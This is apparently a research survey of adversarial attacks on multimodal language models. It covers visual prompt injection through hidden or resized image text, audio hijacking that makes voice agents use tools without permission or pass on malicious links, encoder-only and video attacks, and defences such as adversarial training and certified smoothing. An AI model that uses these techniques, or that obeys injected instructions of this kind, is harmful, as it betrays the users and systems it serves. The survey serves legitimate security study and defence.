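| Image, moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| Image, heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| Image, very small text | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |

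Another run with clear text of the same size gave 7.7%, 16.4%, 73.8% and 48.2%, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

FigStep, an earlier method that gets around safety training by putting requests in images, succeeded 82.5% of the time on open models, according to Balakrishnan and colleagues. In their own tests, GPT-4o and Claude complied much less often with images than with typed text. Part of the drop came from requests with computer-generated suffixes of the kind Zou and colleagues introduced. On GPT-4o, these requests succeeded in 76.4% of attempts as text and 4.9% as images. Such suffixes may depend on exact tokens, which a model might not recover from an image. This can't be the whole explanation, because the suffixes worked equally well in both forms on Qwen3-VL.

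These attacks, which Balakrishnan and colleagues call prompt injection, are jailbreaks delivered as images. The user told the model to follow the instructions in the image, so the model had good reason to treat the text as the user's request, and the experiment measured whether it would refuse something harmful. In a test of prompt injection, the user has to ask for something other than what is written in the image. Rando and colleagues point out that success is then often easier to judge, because researchers can check whether the model took a particular action, such as sending an email. They add that handwritten commands to ignore earlier instructions often work.

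*Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports that the security company DeepKeep says it has done this with images. In one of its tests, a developer asked a model to add an information page to a website. Instructions hidden in an image in a code repository led the model to also add a login system with an administrator account. DeepKeep lists GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 among the affected models. This is a vendor's claim, and the article gives no success rates.

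### Text that people overlook

DeepKeep mentions white text on a white background. The two whites must differ slightly, or the image would contain no text. A person may miss a difference of a few brightness levels, but the model's software receives the exact value of every pixel. The low-contrast results in the table are weak evidence that models can use such differences, because people can also read black text at half its normal contrast. People may also miss text because it is tiny or because it is in an image that an AI agent downloads and never displays.

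Image resizing offers another way to hide text. Suppose software shrinks a photograph of 3,024 by 3,024 pixels to 336 by 336. Each pixel of the small picture replaces a 9-by-9 block of 81 pixels. Some resizing methods keep one pixel from each block and ignore the other 80. An attacker who knows which pixels the method keeps can make them form a different picture while changing only about 1.2% of the photograph. A person looking at the full-size photograph sees slight speckling at most, but the model receives the hidden picture.

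Security researchers have known about this weakness since at least 2019. It largely disappears if the software averages each block of pixels when it shrinks the image, because changing one pixel from black to white then shifts the average by only about three levels out of 255. Showing users the shrunken image would also reveal the attack. A perturbation budget is a poor way to describe this attack, since the changed pixels may differ from the originals by far more than eight levels even though a person hardly notices them.

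Even with proper averaging, the size of an image can determine which text a model reads. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 images with two texts in the same place, one drawn in sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. At 512 by 512 pixels, ten people read both texts completely in 96% of the images. Six models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families read the outlined text in 80% to almost 100% of the images, but the shaded text in at most 1%, even when the prompt explained that there were two texts and how to read each. At 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared, so people and models could read only the shaded text, which the models got right in 94% to 100% of cases.

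At full size, people can read this text and the models can't. But a filter that checks an image at one size could approve one sentence while a model reads a different one at another size.

### Captions, blurred instructions and road signs

When it is unclear whether an attack depends on the words in a picture or on its exact pixels, a tester can replace the suspicious part with the same words in clear type. If the attack still works, the words caused it; otherwise, the exact pixels mattered.

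The size of a change to an image doesn't show which mistake the model made. For example, a photograph of a dog could have the caption "piggy bank" added so faintly that no pixel changes by more than eight levels. Classifier researchers would count this as a small perturbation because it is within the usual limit. If a clear version of the caption also makes the model answer "piggy bank", the faint caption is a typographic attack as well. If the faint text is instead an instruction and the model follows it, the change is a prompt injection within the same limit.

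An attacker can combine the two kinds of attack by perturbing an image of a blurred instruction. Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, took 50 harmful requests that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had followed as typed text but not as heavily blurred images. After the researchers added a calculated perturbation to the images, Claude complied with 28% and GPT-4o with 10%. The perturbation often made the text readable to the model, although the picture looked much the same to a person. With very small text, the perturbation reduced the number of requests GPT-4o couldn't read from 35 to 10, but refusals rose from 10 to 28, and GPT-4o complied with only one request.

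Because the researchers chose requests that had failed, a few might have succeeded on a second try without any perturbation. This could explain some of the smaller gains, but hardly Claude's 28%, since Claude had complied with only 0.7% of all the heavily blurred requests in the larger study.

A misleading road sign is harder to classify. If someone puts up a realistic 80 km/h sign on a street where the limit is 30, a model that reads "80" and speeds up has perceived the sign correctly and done what drivers are supposed to do. A human driver new to the street might do the same. Checking the forged sign against a map would help more than a better encoder. If the sign instead tells automated cars to ignore pedestrians, a model that obeys has made the mistake that prompt injection exploits, because no road authority gives such orders. Ignoring all text in pictures would prevent that mistake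 but make the model useless for driving. The model has to judge whether the text comes from someone entitled to give the instruction, and the picture alone often isn't enough to tell.

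## Attacks through sound and video

Language models take in sound and video through encoders, as they do images, so an attacker can alter a recording in much the same way as a photograph. Recordings are harder to attack, though, because they extend over time. To put a sentence into a transcript, the attacker has to control a speech recogniser's output for several seconds, and someone who alters a video usually doesn't know which frames the model will receive. At first, optimised audio attacks hardly transferred between speech recognisers. Poor transfer looks like a weaker protection now that many models start from the same public encoders.

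### How a changed waveform changes a transcript

The speech recognisers that researchers attacked first cut a recording into short frames, typically 20 milliseconds long. For each frame, the network assigns a probability to every letter and to a blank. A decoder then merges repeated letters and drops the blanks, so "ll-oo-ckk" becomes "lock". Many strings reduce to the same text. With only three frames, "no" can come from nno, noo, n-o, -no or no-. The probability of a transcript $y$ for a recording $x$ is therefore a sum over all the strings $\pi$ that reduce to it:

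$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to y} \; \prod_t p_t(\pi_t \mid x)$$

The attacker chooses a text $y'$ and looks for a change $\delta$ to the waveform that makes this text likely:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log p(y' \mid x+\delta) + c\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

The first term falls as the chosen text becomes more probable, and the second keeps the change quiet. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used this kind of attack on DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser, and could make it transcribe a recording as any phrase they chose. The best earlier targeted attack, Houdini, could only produce phrases that sounded like the original. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, report a 100% success rate for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which needed full access to the model's weights.

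### What a listener would notice

A limit of 8/255 per pixel has no direct equivalent in sound, because whether people notice a change depends on what else they hear at that moment. A faint hiss that is obvious in a pause can't be heard under a loud vowel. Loudness also doesn't grow in proportion to physical intensity. According to *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), the intensity has to rise eightfold before a sound seems twice as loud.

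Researchers usually report how much stronger the recording is than the change, in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

A change at 30 decibels has a thousandth of the recording's power, or about 3% of its amplitude, and one at 20 decibels has 10% of the amplitude. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) estimate that noise starts to disturb comprehension at roughly 20 decibels and is roughly imperceptible at 30 to 40, though they warn that hearing doesn't follow such measures closely. Carlini and Wagner limited the loudness of the change at every moment, not only on average, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

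Later attacks use a model of human hearing to place the change at frequencies where louder speech covers it. When Olivier and Raj tried one, it succeeded almost exactly as often as the ordinary attack. So attackers can make the change harder to hear with little loss in success rate, at least when they have the target model's weights.

### Thousands of attempts and no transfer

Abdullah and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech that differed only in their random seed. They took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and altered them to make one copy write one of 11 phrases, such as "open the door". None of the 17,243 resulting adversarial examples made another copy write the phrase or even include it among its ten most likely transcripts. Projected gradient descent produced another 239,968 examples, and none of those transferred either.

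Giving the copies the same seed didn't help. Graphics cards don't carry out calculations in exactly the same way each time, so two training runs with the same setup end with slightly different networks. An attacker who knew everything about how the developer trained the model, but didn't have the weights, would still have failed.

By contrast, targeted pixel changes transferred well between Gupta and colleagues' ten copies of the image classifier ResNet18. But those copies chose among ten classes, while a speech recogniser chooses among all possible sentences. Abdullah and colleagues tested an easier case for speech, in which the target was the recogniser copy's own second guess, so that "Mary had a little lamb" might become "Mary belittled a lamb". These attacks transferred in 6.5% of cases with quiet changes and 40% with louder ones. With the third guess as the target, the rates fell to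 3.0% and 31%.

Making a speech recogniser produce a wrong transcript is much easier than making it produce the words an attacker chose. Researchers usually measure the damage by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the reference text. Żelasko and colleagues altered recordings to control a newer, transformer-based recogniser, then tested them on DeepSpeech 2. DeepSpeech 2's word error rate rose from 10.9% to 81.2%, but it produced almost none of the words the attackers wanted. Recordings altered to control DeepSpeech 2 raised the newer model's error rate only from 4.4% to 17.9%. They may have had less effect because the attack on the newer model needed larger, and therefore louder, changes.

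### Loud changes that did transfer

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, disputed the conclusion that audio attacks don't transfer. They suspected that the earlier examples were too closely fitted to one model. They used the same basic attack on DeepSpeech but optimised the changes to withstand added noise, then sent the resulting audio to Microsoft's commercial recogniser.

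Adversarial examples for five of the ten phrases tested transferred to another speech recognition system. For "turn off the light", 87 of the 92 examples that worked on DeepSpeech also worked on Microsoft's service, but none worked on either of two later versions of DeepSpeech. For "open the front door", only 13 of 59 worked on Microsoft's service.

The experiment shows that transfer is possible, but its conditions favored the attack. The signal-to-noise ratio was between about 4 and 12 decibels, so the amplitude of the change was between a quarter and two-thirds that of the original music. An example counted as a success if the phrase appeared among the five most likely transcripts from Microsoft's system. The examples for each phrase came from successive stages of one attack on one two-second clip, so the 87 successes out of 92 are closer to one success than to 87 independent ones.

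The researchers also noticed that the attack worked best when the clip was about as long as the spoken phrase. With a four-second clip, DeepSpeech would accept the word "weather" stretched to about twice its normal length, but other recognisers might not. This suggests the examples that transferred contained something close to real speech. Similarly, the image jailbreaks by Cui and colleagues began to transfer when shapes resembling letters appeared in them.

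### Models that learn from unlabelled speech

Olivier and Raj found that attacks partly transferred between versions of the recogniser Wav2Vec2, even though they failed between older designs. Loudness can't explain this exception. Like many recent recognisers, Wav2Vec2 first goes through self-supervised pretraining, in which it learns to predict hidden parts of recordings that have no transcripts. Developers then train it on a smaller set of transcribed speech.

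Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) followed this up with a larger test in *Watch What You Pretrain For*. Hadi Abdullah had led the study in which nothing transferred. The team altered 85 short recordings, at an average of 30 decibels, using two pretrained models as surrogates and a third to decide when to stop. They then tested the recordings on 12 other models and measured success as one minus the word error rate against the target sentence. This is roughly the share of the attacker's words that come out right, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that half the attempts succeeded completely.

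| Models attacked | Score for the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|
| Six pretrained on similar recordings to the surrogates | 50% to 81% |
| Two pretrained on other or additional recordings | 20% and 22% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6% to 8% |

All eight pretrained models lost the original sentence completely.

The models in this comparison differed in many ways, so the researchers also trained versions of Wav2Vec2 without pretraining. These were less accurate, with word error rates of 9% to 11%, so a fair comparison needs a pretrained version with a similar error rate. One with an error rate of 11% was still vulnerable. Attacks prepared on two larger pretrained models got about 43% of the target's characters right on it, compared with 7% to 11% on the versions without pretraining. Two random sentences score up to about 20% on this measure. These results are good evidence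 that pretraining itself causes the vulnerability.

Their explanation starts with how specific the target is. There are about $10^{26}$ sequences of five English words, so making a model write a particular one is a far more specific goal than making it say "cat". In a test on image classifiers, they required an attack to control the model's first choice, then its first two choices in order, and so on. As the number of required choices grew, the attack kept working on the original model more than 95% of the time, but transfer fell from over 30% to around 10%, or chance level. In speech, they made the target less specific by requiring only the word "But" at the start of an otherwise correct transcript. This attack transferred between five models that had no self-supervised pretraining in 18% of cases on average.

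An attack with a more specific target probably has to use more of the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, and the second model has to respond to the same patterns for the attack to work on it. A recogniser trained only to transcribe can ignore much of the sound, and two such recognisers may ignore different parts. A network that has to predict the sound itself needs to learn nearly all of it, so two such networks should have more patterns in common. Olivier and colleagues present this overlap as a hypothesis and didn't measure it.

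### Hijacking audio language models

Users attacking an audio language model can read a jailbreak aloud or randomly distort a spoken request until the model complies with one version. As with images, hidden changes to the audio matter when the attacker is a third party.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with an attack called AudioHijack. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a meeting recording that an attacker has altered without knowing what the user would ask. The attack makes the model begin its reply with a sentence the attacker chose, such as one agreeing to send an email, and the model usually carries on as if the user had asked for it. The researchers optimised each recording over 100 user requests and tested it on 100 new ones. On one model, recordings optimised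 for a single request worked on new requests in 18% to 65% of attempts, depending on the attacker's goal, while those optimised for many requests worked in more than 77%.

AudioHijack reached average success rates between 79% and 96% on 13 open models, depending on the attacker's goal. The main exception was SpeechGPT, at 15% to 42%. SpeechGPT turns sound into codes from a list of only 1,000, which means that many small changes to the sound disappear when the model picks the nearest code. Two other models that use codes had lists of more than 16,300 and were about as vulnerable as the rest, so using codes is poor protection on its own.

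The attack also works when it alters only part of a recording. Changing 15 seconds of a one-minute clip succeeded in 97% of attempts. In a ten-minute clip, changing 15 seconds succeeded in 58% of attempts and changing 30 seconds in 89%. These figures are for the easiest kind of goal, making the smallest of the models respond that it heard nothing.

AudioHijack reshapes the recording so that the change sounds like echo in a room, rather than adding noise. The researchers chose not to hide noise beneath louder sounds because earlier work had shown that simple filters remove it. Their changes scored well on automatic measures of sound quality, at about 29 decibels for speech. But they compared the altered speech with a version of the original that already had an echo, so the score leaves out the echo itself. They call the changes "imperceptible" but did not test them on listeners.

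### From open models to commercial agents

The researchers then sent altered recordings to three commercial voice agents, one hosted by Microsoft and two by Mistral. They had made the recordings using open models and sent only the ones that had already worked against those models.

| What the attack made the agent do | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim it heard nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
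| Refuse an ordinary request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Take on another persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Use a tool without permission | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini, the surrogate was the public release of the same model, so high success rates are expected, as in a white-box attack. They mainly show that a different prompt format on the company's servers doesn't stop the attack. Voxtral Small is a better test of transfer because its language model is about eight times as large as that of its surrogate, Voxtral Mini, though both use the same audio encoder. The attack still worked in many attempts, except when it required an exact web address, which is consistent with the finding that precise targets transfer badly.

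Chen, Wang and colleagues say only that the attack doesn't generalise well enough between unrelated families of models, and they give no figures. Their results are little help in predicting whether the attack would work on an agent whose developer has never published a related model.

### Attacking only the encoder

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, left the language model out of the attack altogether. Their target was Qwen2-Audio, an open model that uses the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's public speech recogniser. They generated a recording of a voice speaking the target phrase and ran it through the encoder, which gave one vector for each short stretch of time. Then they looked for a single change $\delta$ that would make any other recording produce nearly the same vectors:

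$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} \Big( 1 - \cos\big(h_t(x+\delta),\, h_t(x_{\text{target}})\big) \Big) \right]$$

Here $h_t$ is the encoder's vector at time $t$, $L$ is the number of vectors, and the average is over training recordings $x$. This combines an embedding attack with a universal perturbation. The order of the vectors matters because the phrase has to progress over time as it would in real speech.

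They trained one change per phrase on read English speech and tested each on 1,000 recordings from each of three other collections: more difficult read speech, telephone-style speech with American, British and Australian accents, and one-second recordings of single words. The change for "Unlock the door" made Qwen2-Audio transcribe that phrase for 92.6% of recordings on average, and the change for "I will delete your data" succeeded for 91.5%. For "Hey Qwen", the average was 72.8%, counting spelling variants, and the rate on the one-second recordings was 61.0%. Random noise with the same limit never produced any of the phrases.

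Because the attack skips the language model, it needed about half the memory of an attack on the whole system and ran 3.7 times as fast. At the reported speed, a full run takes about an hour on one workstation graphics card. After that, adding the change to a new recording takes almost no computation.

Ziv and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the transcript matched the phrase exactly. They did not test whether a model would obey the phrase, which is a question of prompt injection. A model asked to summarise a file containing "Unlock the door" may simply report those words. Ziv and colleagues also tested only Qwen2-Audio, although they argue that the attack matters because many products share one encoder.

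### Does sharing Whisper undo the earlier protection?

Attacks on DeepSpeech failed to transfer because separately trained networks differ in small ways. If two companies build on the same encoder without changing its weights, that part of their products is identical. For Whisper, the relevant fact is that the weights are the same. The evidence on self-supervised pretraining doesn't settle whether attacks on Whisper transfer, because OpenAI trained it on recordings with transcripts.

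Attacks developed on a public speech recogniser can also spoil the transcripts of private versions built from it. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) trained Whisper and other public recognisers further on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, as a company might do in private. They then altered recordings using only the public versions, keeping the changes at least 27 decibels below the speech. The average word error rate of the private versions rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. The weakness persisted even after further training on as much as 1,000 hours of speech. Keeping a private version secret therefore gives a company little protection if attackers know which public model it came from.

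Making a model output text the attacker has chosen is less certain to work. Olivier and Raj had attacked two older speech recognisers that shared an encoder but used different methods to turn its output into text. An untargeted attack on one ruined the other's transcripts, but when the attack was targeted, the other recogniser still got 86% of the attacker's chosen words wrong. The results on Voxtral Small are better for the attacker, though uneven.

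The encoder-only attack should transfer better than either, because it imitates the vectors of real speech, which every model built on the same encoder has been trained to interpret. Embedding attacks on images probably transfer for a similar reason. This is an inference, but researchers could easily test it on audio by playing the finished recordings from the Qwen2-Audio study to several other models that contain Whisper, some with the encoder unchanged and some with it trained further.

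### Why a few altered frames may miss

A ten-second video at 30 frames a second has 300 frames, and a model might use only eight of them. Suppose an attacker alters nine frames, or 3% of the total, without knowing which eight the model will pick. The chance that the model receives at least one altered frame is about

$$1 - 0.97^8 \approx 0.22$$

If an attacker alters 30% of the frames, some of the eight sampled frames will very likely be altered, but the chance that all eight are is only $0.3^8$, or about one in 15,000. Many models also average information over time, so one altered frame among eight has only a fraction of the effect it would have alone.

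Compression is another obstacle. Video formats store most frames as differences from their neighbours and discard fine detail, and platforms often compress uploaded files again. Compression therefore tends to remove a faint pattern that flickers from frame to frame. Feeding pixel values directly to the model avoids this problem, so the measured success rate may be higher than it would be for a video uploaded to a platform.

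Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, dealt with the sampling problem by altering every frame. They divided each video into short clips, computed a change for the first frame of each clip and copied it to the rest. The copied change usually works on those frames too, because neighbouring frames look alike. Using BLIP-2, a model for still images, as the surrogate, the attack pushed the representation of each frame away from the original and from a caption describing the scene, while keeping the changes within a limit of 16/255.

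They tested four open video language models on short questions about the videos and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers. An attack counted as successful if the model answered correctly before it and incorrectly after it.

| Model | Attack success rate | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 48.4% | 60.9% | 34.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 45.5% | 49.0% | 29.3% |
| VideoChat | 63.1% | 60.2% | 26.1% |
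| Video-LLaMA | 74.9% | 53.8% | 17.1% |

The average success rate was 58.0%, compared with 32.7% when the researchers didn't copy the changes to the remaining frames. On a second set of videos, the average was 58% in the paper's abstract and 61% in its results table.

Attacks prepared on one of the video models transferred less well. The strongest one succeeded in 64% of attempts on Video-LLaMA, the model it was made for, but in only 12% to 25% on the other three. An image model can serve as a surrogate for a video model because most video models run each frame through an image encoder. Video-LLaMA and VideoChat, the two most vulnerable models, also use parts of BLIP-2, which may explain why the attack prepared on BLIP-2 worked best on them.

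The accuracy columns are more reliable than the success rates, because a model whose answers vary slightly between runs will get some questions wrong on a second try even without an attack. One older attack had a 15% success rate on LLaVA-NeXT-Video although the model's accuracy rose from 49.0% to 51.3%. The new attack lowered accuracy by 20 to 37 percentage points, so most of its effect is real. All four models are small by current standards, and the attacker only had to cause errors, not produce a particular answer.

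The CAVALRY-V attack of 2025 trains a network to generate changes for video directly, and was also tested on commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0. VidDoS, from 2026, is designed to make a video model write extremely long answers, which wastes computing time and delays the reply. In a system that has to react quickly, this delay can do as much harm as a wrong answer.

### Surviving a camera or a loudspeaker

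The attacks described so far edit a digital file. When an attacker prints a sign instead, a camera captures it from an unknown distance and angle and in unknown light. A sound played from a loudspeaker picks up echoes and background noise before it reaches a microphone. These distortions often make small, exact changes ineffective. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) reports that random noise too faint to hear was enough to undo most of Carlini and Wagner's examples.

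Athalye and colleagues proposed a general solution for images in 2018. Instead of optimising a change for one view, the attacker optimises its average effect over many simulated views $t$:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} \big[ \log p(y' \mid t(x+\delta)) \big]$$

Suppose an attack must raise a classifier's score by 2 to succeed. One pattern raises it by 6 when seen from the front but lowers it by 1 when seen from the side, and another raises it by 3 from both positions. The second pattern has the higher average, 3 against 2.5, and works from both positions, while the first fails from the side. Athalye and colleagues optimized the average effect across viewpoints to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles.

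Also in 2018, Eykholt and colleagues used a similar method to design black and white stickers for a stop sign. A classifier labeled the sign a speed limit sign in every test photograph taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car. The stickers were plainly visible and, like graffiti, could cover only a small part of the sign, but the attacker could change that part completely. This limit is more realistic for a physical object than restricting the change to a few brightness levels per pixel, because a camera would hardly record such small changes.

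The same idea works for sound, with simulated rooms in place of viewing angles. CommanderSong, an attack from 2018, hid commands in music and worked over the air, but it was tested only on music. Other researchers later attacked commercial voice devices. As with the stop sign, an attack doesn't have to rely on a mistake by the neural network. Researchers have also sent commands to voice assistants with ultrasound and with a laser pointed at the microphone.

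Averaging over conditions has become a standard part of attacks on multimodal language models, even when nothing physical is involved. AudioHijack averages over many user requests and M-Attack over random crops, both to prepare the attack for conditions the attacker can't predict.

Much less evidence comes from attacks carried out in the physical world. For sound, Ziv and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sadasivan and colleagues in which background noise played through the air made audio language models follow particular commands or give worse answers to other people. For images, researchers have placed written instructions in real scenes, which works because the model can read them. AudioHijack's developers tested commercial agents by sending them files and left tests on phones and smart speakers for future work. Huang and colleagues also altered video files, not scenes in front of a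 camera.

The claim that an abstract sticker would mislead a language model that helps drive a car is therefore an extrapolation. The 84.8% comes from a small classifier that was given a cropped sign, one frame at a time, and the attackers had its weights. A driving model receives video of the whole junction over several seconds and may have a map. But many such models rely on encoders that attackers can download, and a sticker appears in every frame, so the attacker doesn't have to guess which frames the model will use. A fair test would film the same stickers from a moving car and give the unedited video to the complete driving system, with plain stickers of the same size as a control.

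## Training models to resist small changes

In adversarial training, developers alter training images the way an attacker would and train the model to answer correctly despite the changes. Many researchers consider this the most effective defence for image classifiers. It makes small changes much less damaging, but it takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Multimodal language models can gain some of this protection from image encoders trained this way.

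### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; y)\Big]$$

The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimisation outside is the training. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of labelled images, the training program holds the weights fixed and runs projected gradient descent to find a damaging change to each image. It then holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights slightly to help the network label them correctly. The new weights have different weak points, so the program must attack the network again for each batch.

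Danskin's theorem justifies holding the altered images fixed while adjusting the weights, even though the worst change depends on the weights. It shows that a tiny adjustment of the weights changes the worst-case loss at the same rate as it changes the loss on the current worst image. The theorem assumes that the attack found the worst image, which projected gradient descent can't guarantee.

An example with a linear classifier shows how adversarial training changes the weights. Suppose one strong pattern adds 0.5 to the score for the correct class and 100 faint patterns add 0.02 each, so an ordinary image scores 2.5. An attacker who can shift each pattern's contribution by 0.03 lowers the strong one to 0.47 and each faint one to −0.01. The total drops to −0.53, and the classifier misclassifies the image. If the faint patterns had zero weight, the score would only drop from 0.5 to 0.47. Adversarial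 training therefore pushes the weights on faint patterns towards zero. The classifier then does worse on ordinary images in which the strong pattern is missing or misleading.

Mądry and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Their network classified 46% of the images correctly under the strongest attack they tried, and 64% when they prepared the attack on a different network. They also found that a robust network has to be much larger than an ordinary one, because the boundaries between its classes have to avoid a whole region around each image, which makes them more complicated.

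### How much robustness costs

Every step of an attack requires another forward and backward pass through the network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that with the usual ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much compute as in ordinary training.

Robust networks also need far more data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, and Bartoldson and colleagues used an image generator to make 300 million more. Training their best network, which only sorts thumbnails into ten classes, took over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training Llama 7B, a language model that can write essays, took about $4 \times 10^{22}$, or at most 40 times as many.

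The network by Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, about three percentage points above the previous record. It classified 93.7% of unaltered images correctly, while the best ordinary classifiers get nearly all of them right. MeanSparse, a technique published later in 2024, raised robust accuracy to about 75.3%.

To find out how much further scale could take this, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For images as good as real photographs, they fitted the loss with the formula

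$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the data grow, but $E$ remains. The fitted value corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, so the formula predicts that no amount of computation would bring this method to 100%.

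Human-level performance, which the researchers also put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations. That is about a billion times as many as their best network used, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. The estimate is unreliable because it extrapolates from a formula fitted to much smaller networks, and a better training method would change it. The same study matched the previous record with 20% less computation by choosing a better balance between network size and data. Still, the estimate is a strong reason to doubt that scale alone will solve the problem.

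### When the attack changes the right answer

People also fall short of 100% on these images. Three members of the research team chose the original label for an average of about 64% of the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. Assuming they would have labeled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%. GPT-4 chose the original label for 44% of the same 2,629 images.

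The researchers concluded that 727 of the attacked images no longer clearly matched their labels. In 39% of these, most people made the same wrong choice as the network, often because the image now clearly showed something else. The usual assumption that a change of at most 8/255 doesn't change the correct label was therefore false for about 7% of the test set.

This is probably because the attacked network was robust. A robust network is unaffected by most of the faint patterns that attacks on ordinary networks use, so the attacker has to add something closer to a visible object. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite also found that adversarial images fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust.

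Three colleagues are a small sample, and the attack targeted the network rather than the colleagues, so 90% doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at human vision. The study does show that part of the remaining error comes from the test. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%, still a gap of 17 percentage points.

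### A guarantee based on random noise

Researchers measure robust accuracy by attacking the model, so a stronger attack could lower it. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. The most widely used method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

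The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every pixel value. If the classifier chooses the most common label with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, no change shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the certified radius is

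$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\big(2.326 + 2.326\big) \approx 1.16$$

The proof works because altering the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is short compared with the spread of the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes can't change much. In the worst case, the classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, and the probability of the original label falls from 99% to 91% after a change of length 0.5, to 63% at 1.0, and to 50% at 1.16. These limits hold for any attack, including future ones.

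However, a certified radius of 1.16 is small for an ordinary image. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 8/255 gives a change of length 12.2, more than ten times that radius. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, the radius covers only about three quarters of one brightness level per value. If the attacker changes only some values, by eight levels each, it covers about 1,370 of them, less than 1% of the image. Even on a CIFAR-10 thumbnail, changing every value by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74, which is still outside the radius.

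More noise would extend the guarantee, but reaching 12.2 with the same probabilities would require a $\sigma$ of about 5.2, or five times the range from black to white. No classifier could recognise anything in a picture with that much noise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images against changes of length up to 0.5.

The probabilities also have to be estimated by running the classifier on many noisy copies of each image, so the certificate holds with a high stated confidence rather than with certainty. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image.

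### Why text is harder to certify

Voting works when the model gives exactly the same answer for many noisy copies of an input. Suppose a multimodal language model describes a photograph in 20 words, and each word has a 90% chance of staying the same when noise is added to the image. The whole sentence then stays the same only $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ of the time. The other votes go to slightly different sentences, many of which mean the same thing. The usual procedure can't certify an answer unless it wins more than half the votes.

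Developers could group answers by meaning, or check only whether a reply has some property, such as containing forbidden instructions. A second model would have to judge each reply, and the guarantee would apply to the majority of that model's judgments, including its mistakes. The guarantee would also provide little assurance about any single reply. If 99% of replies are harmless, the majority vote is "harmless", but a user who receives one reply at random still has a 1% chance of getting a harmful one.

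A certificate would also apply to only one image and one question, while people can ask any number of questions about the same image. Producing 100,000 replies to certify one answer would be far too expensive for a chat service.

Smoothing the encoder avoids some of these problems. If the encoder averages its embeddings over many noisy copies of an image, there is a provable limit on how far a small change to the image can move the average. This doesn't guarantee that the text stays the same, because even a tiny movement can change which word the language model ranks as most likely, and every later word depends on that one. Adding random noise to an image once at run time, without a vote, gives no guarantee.

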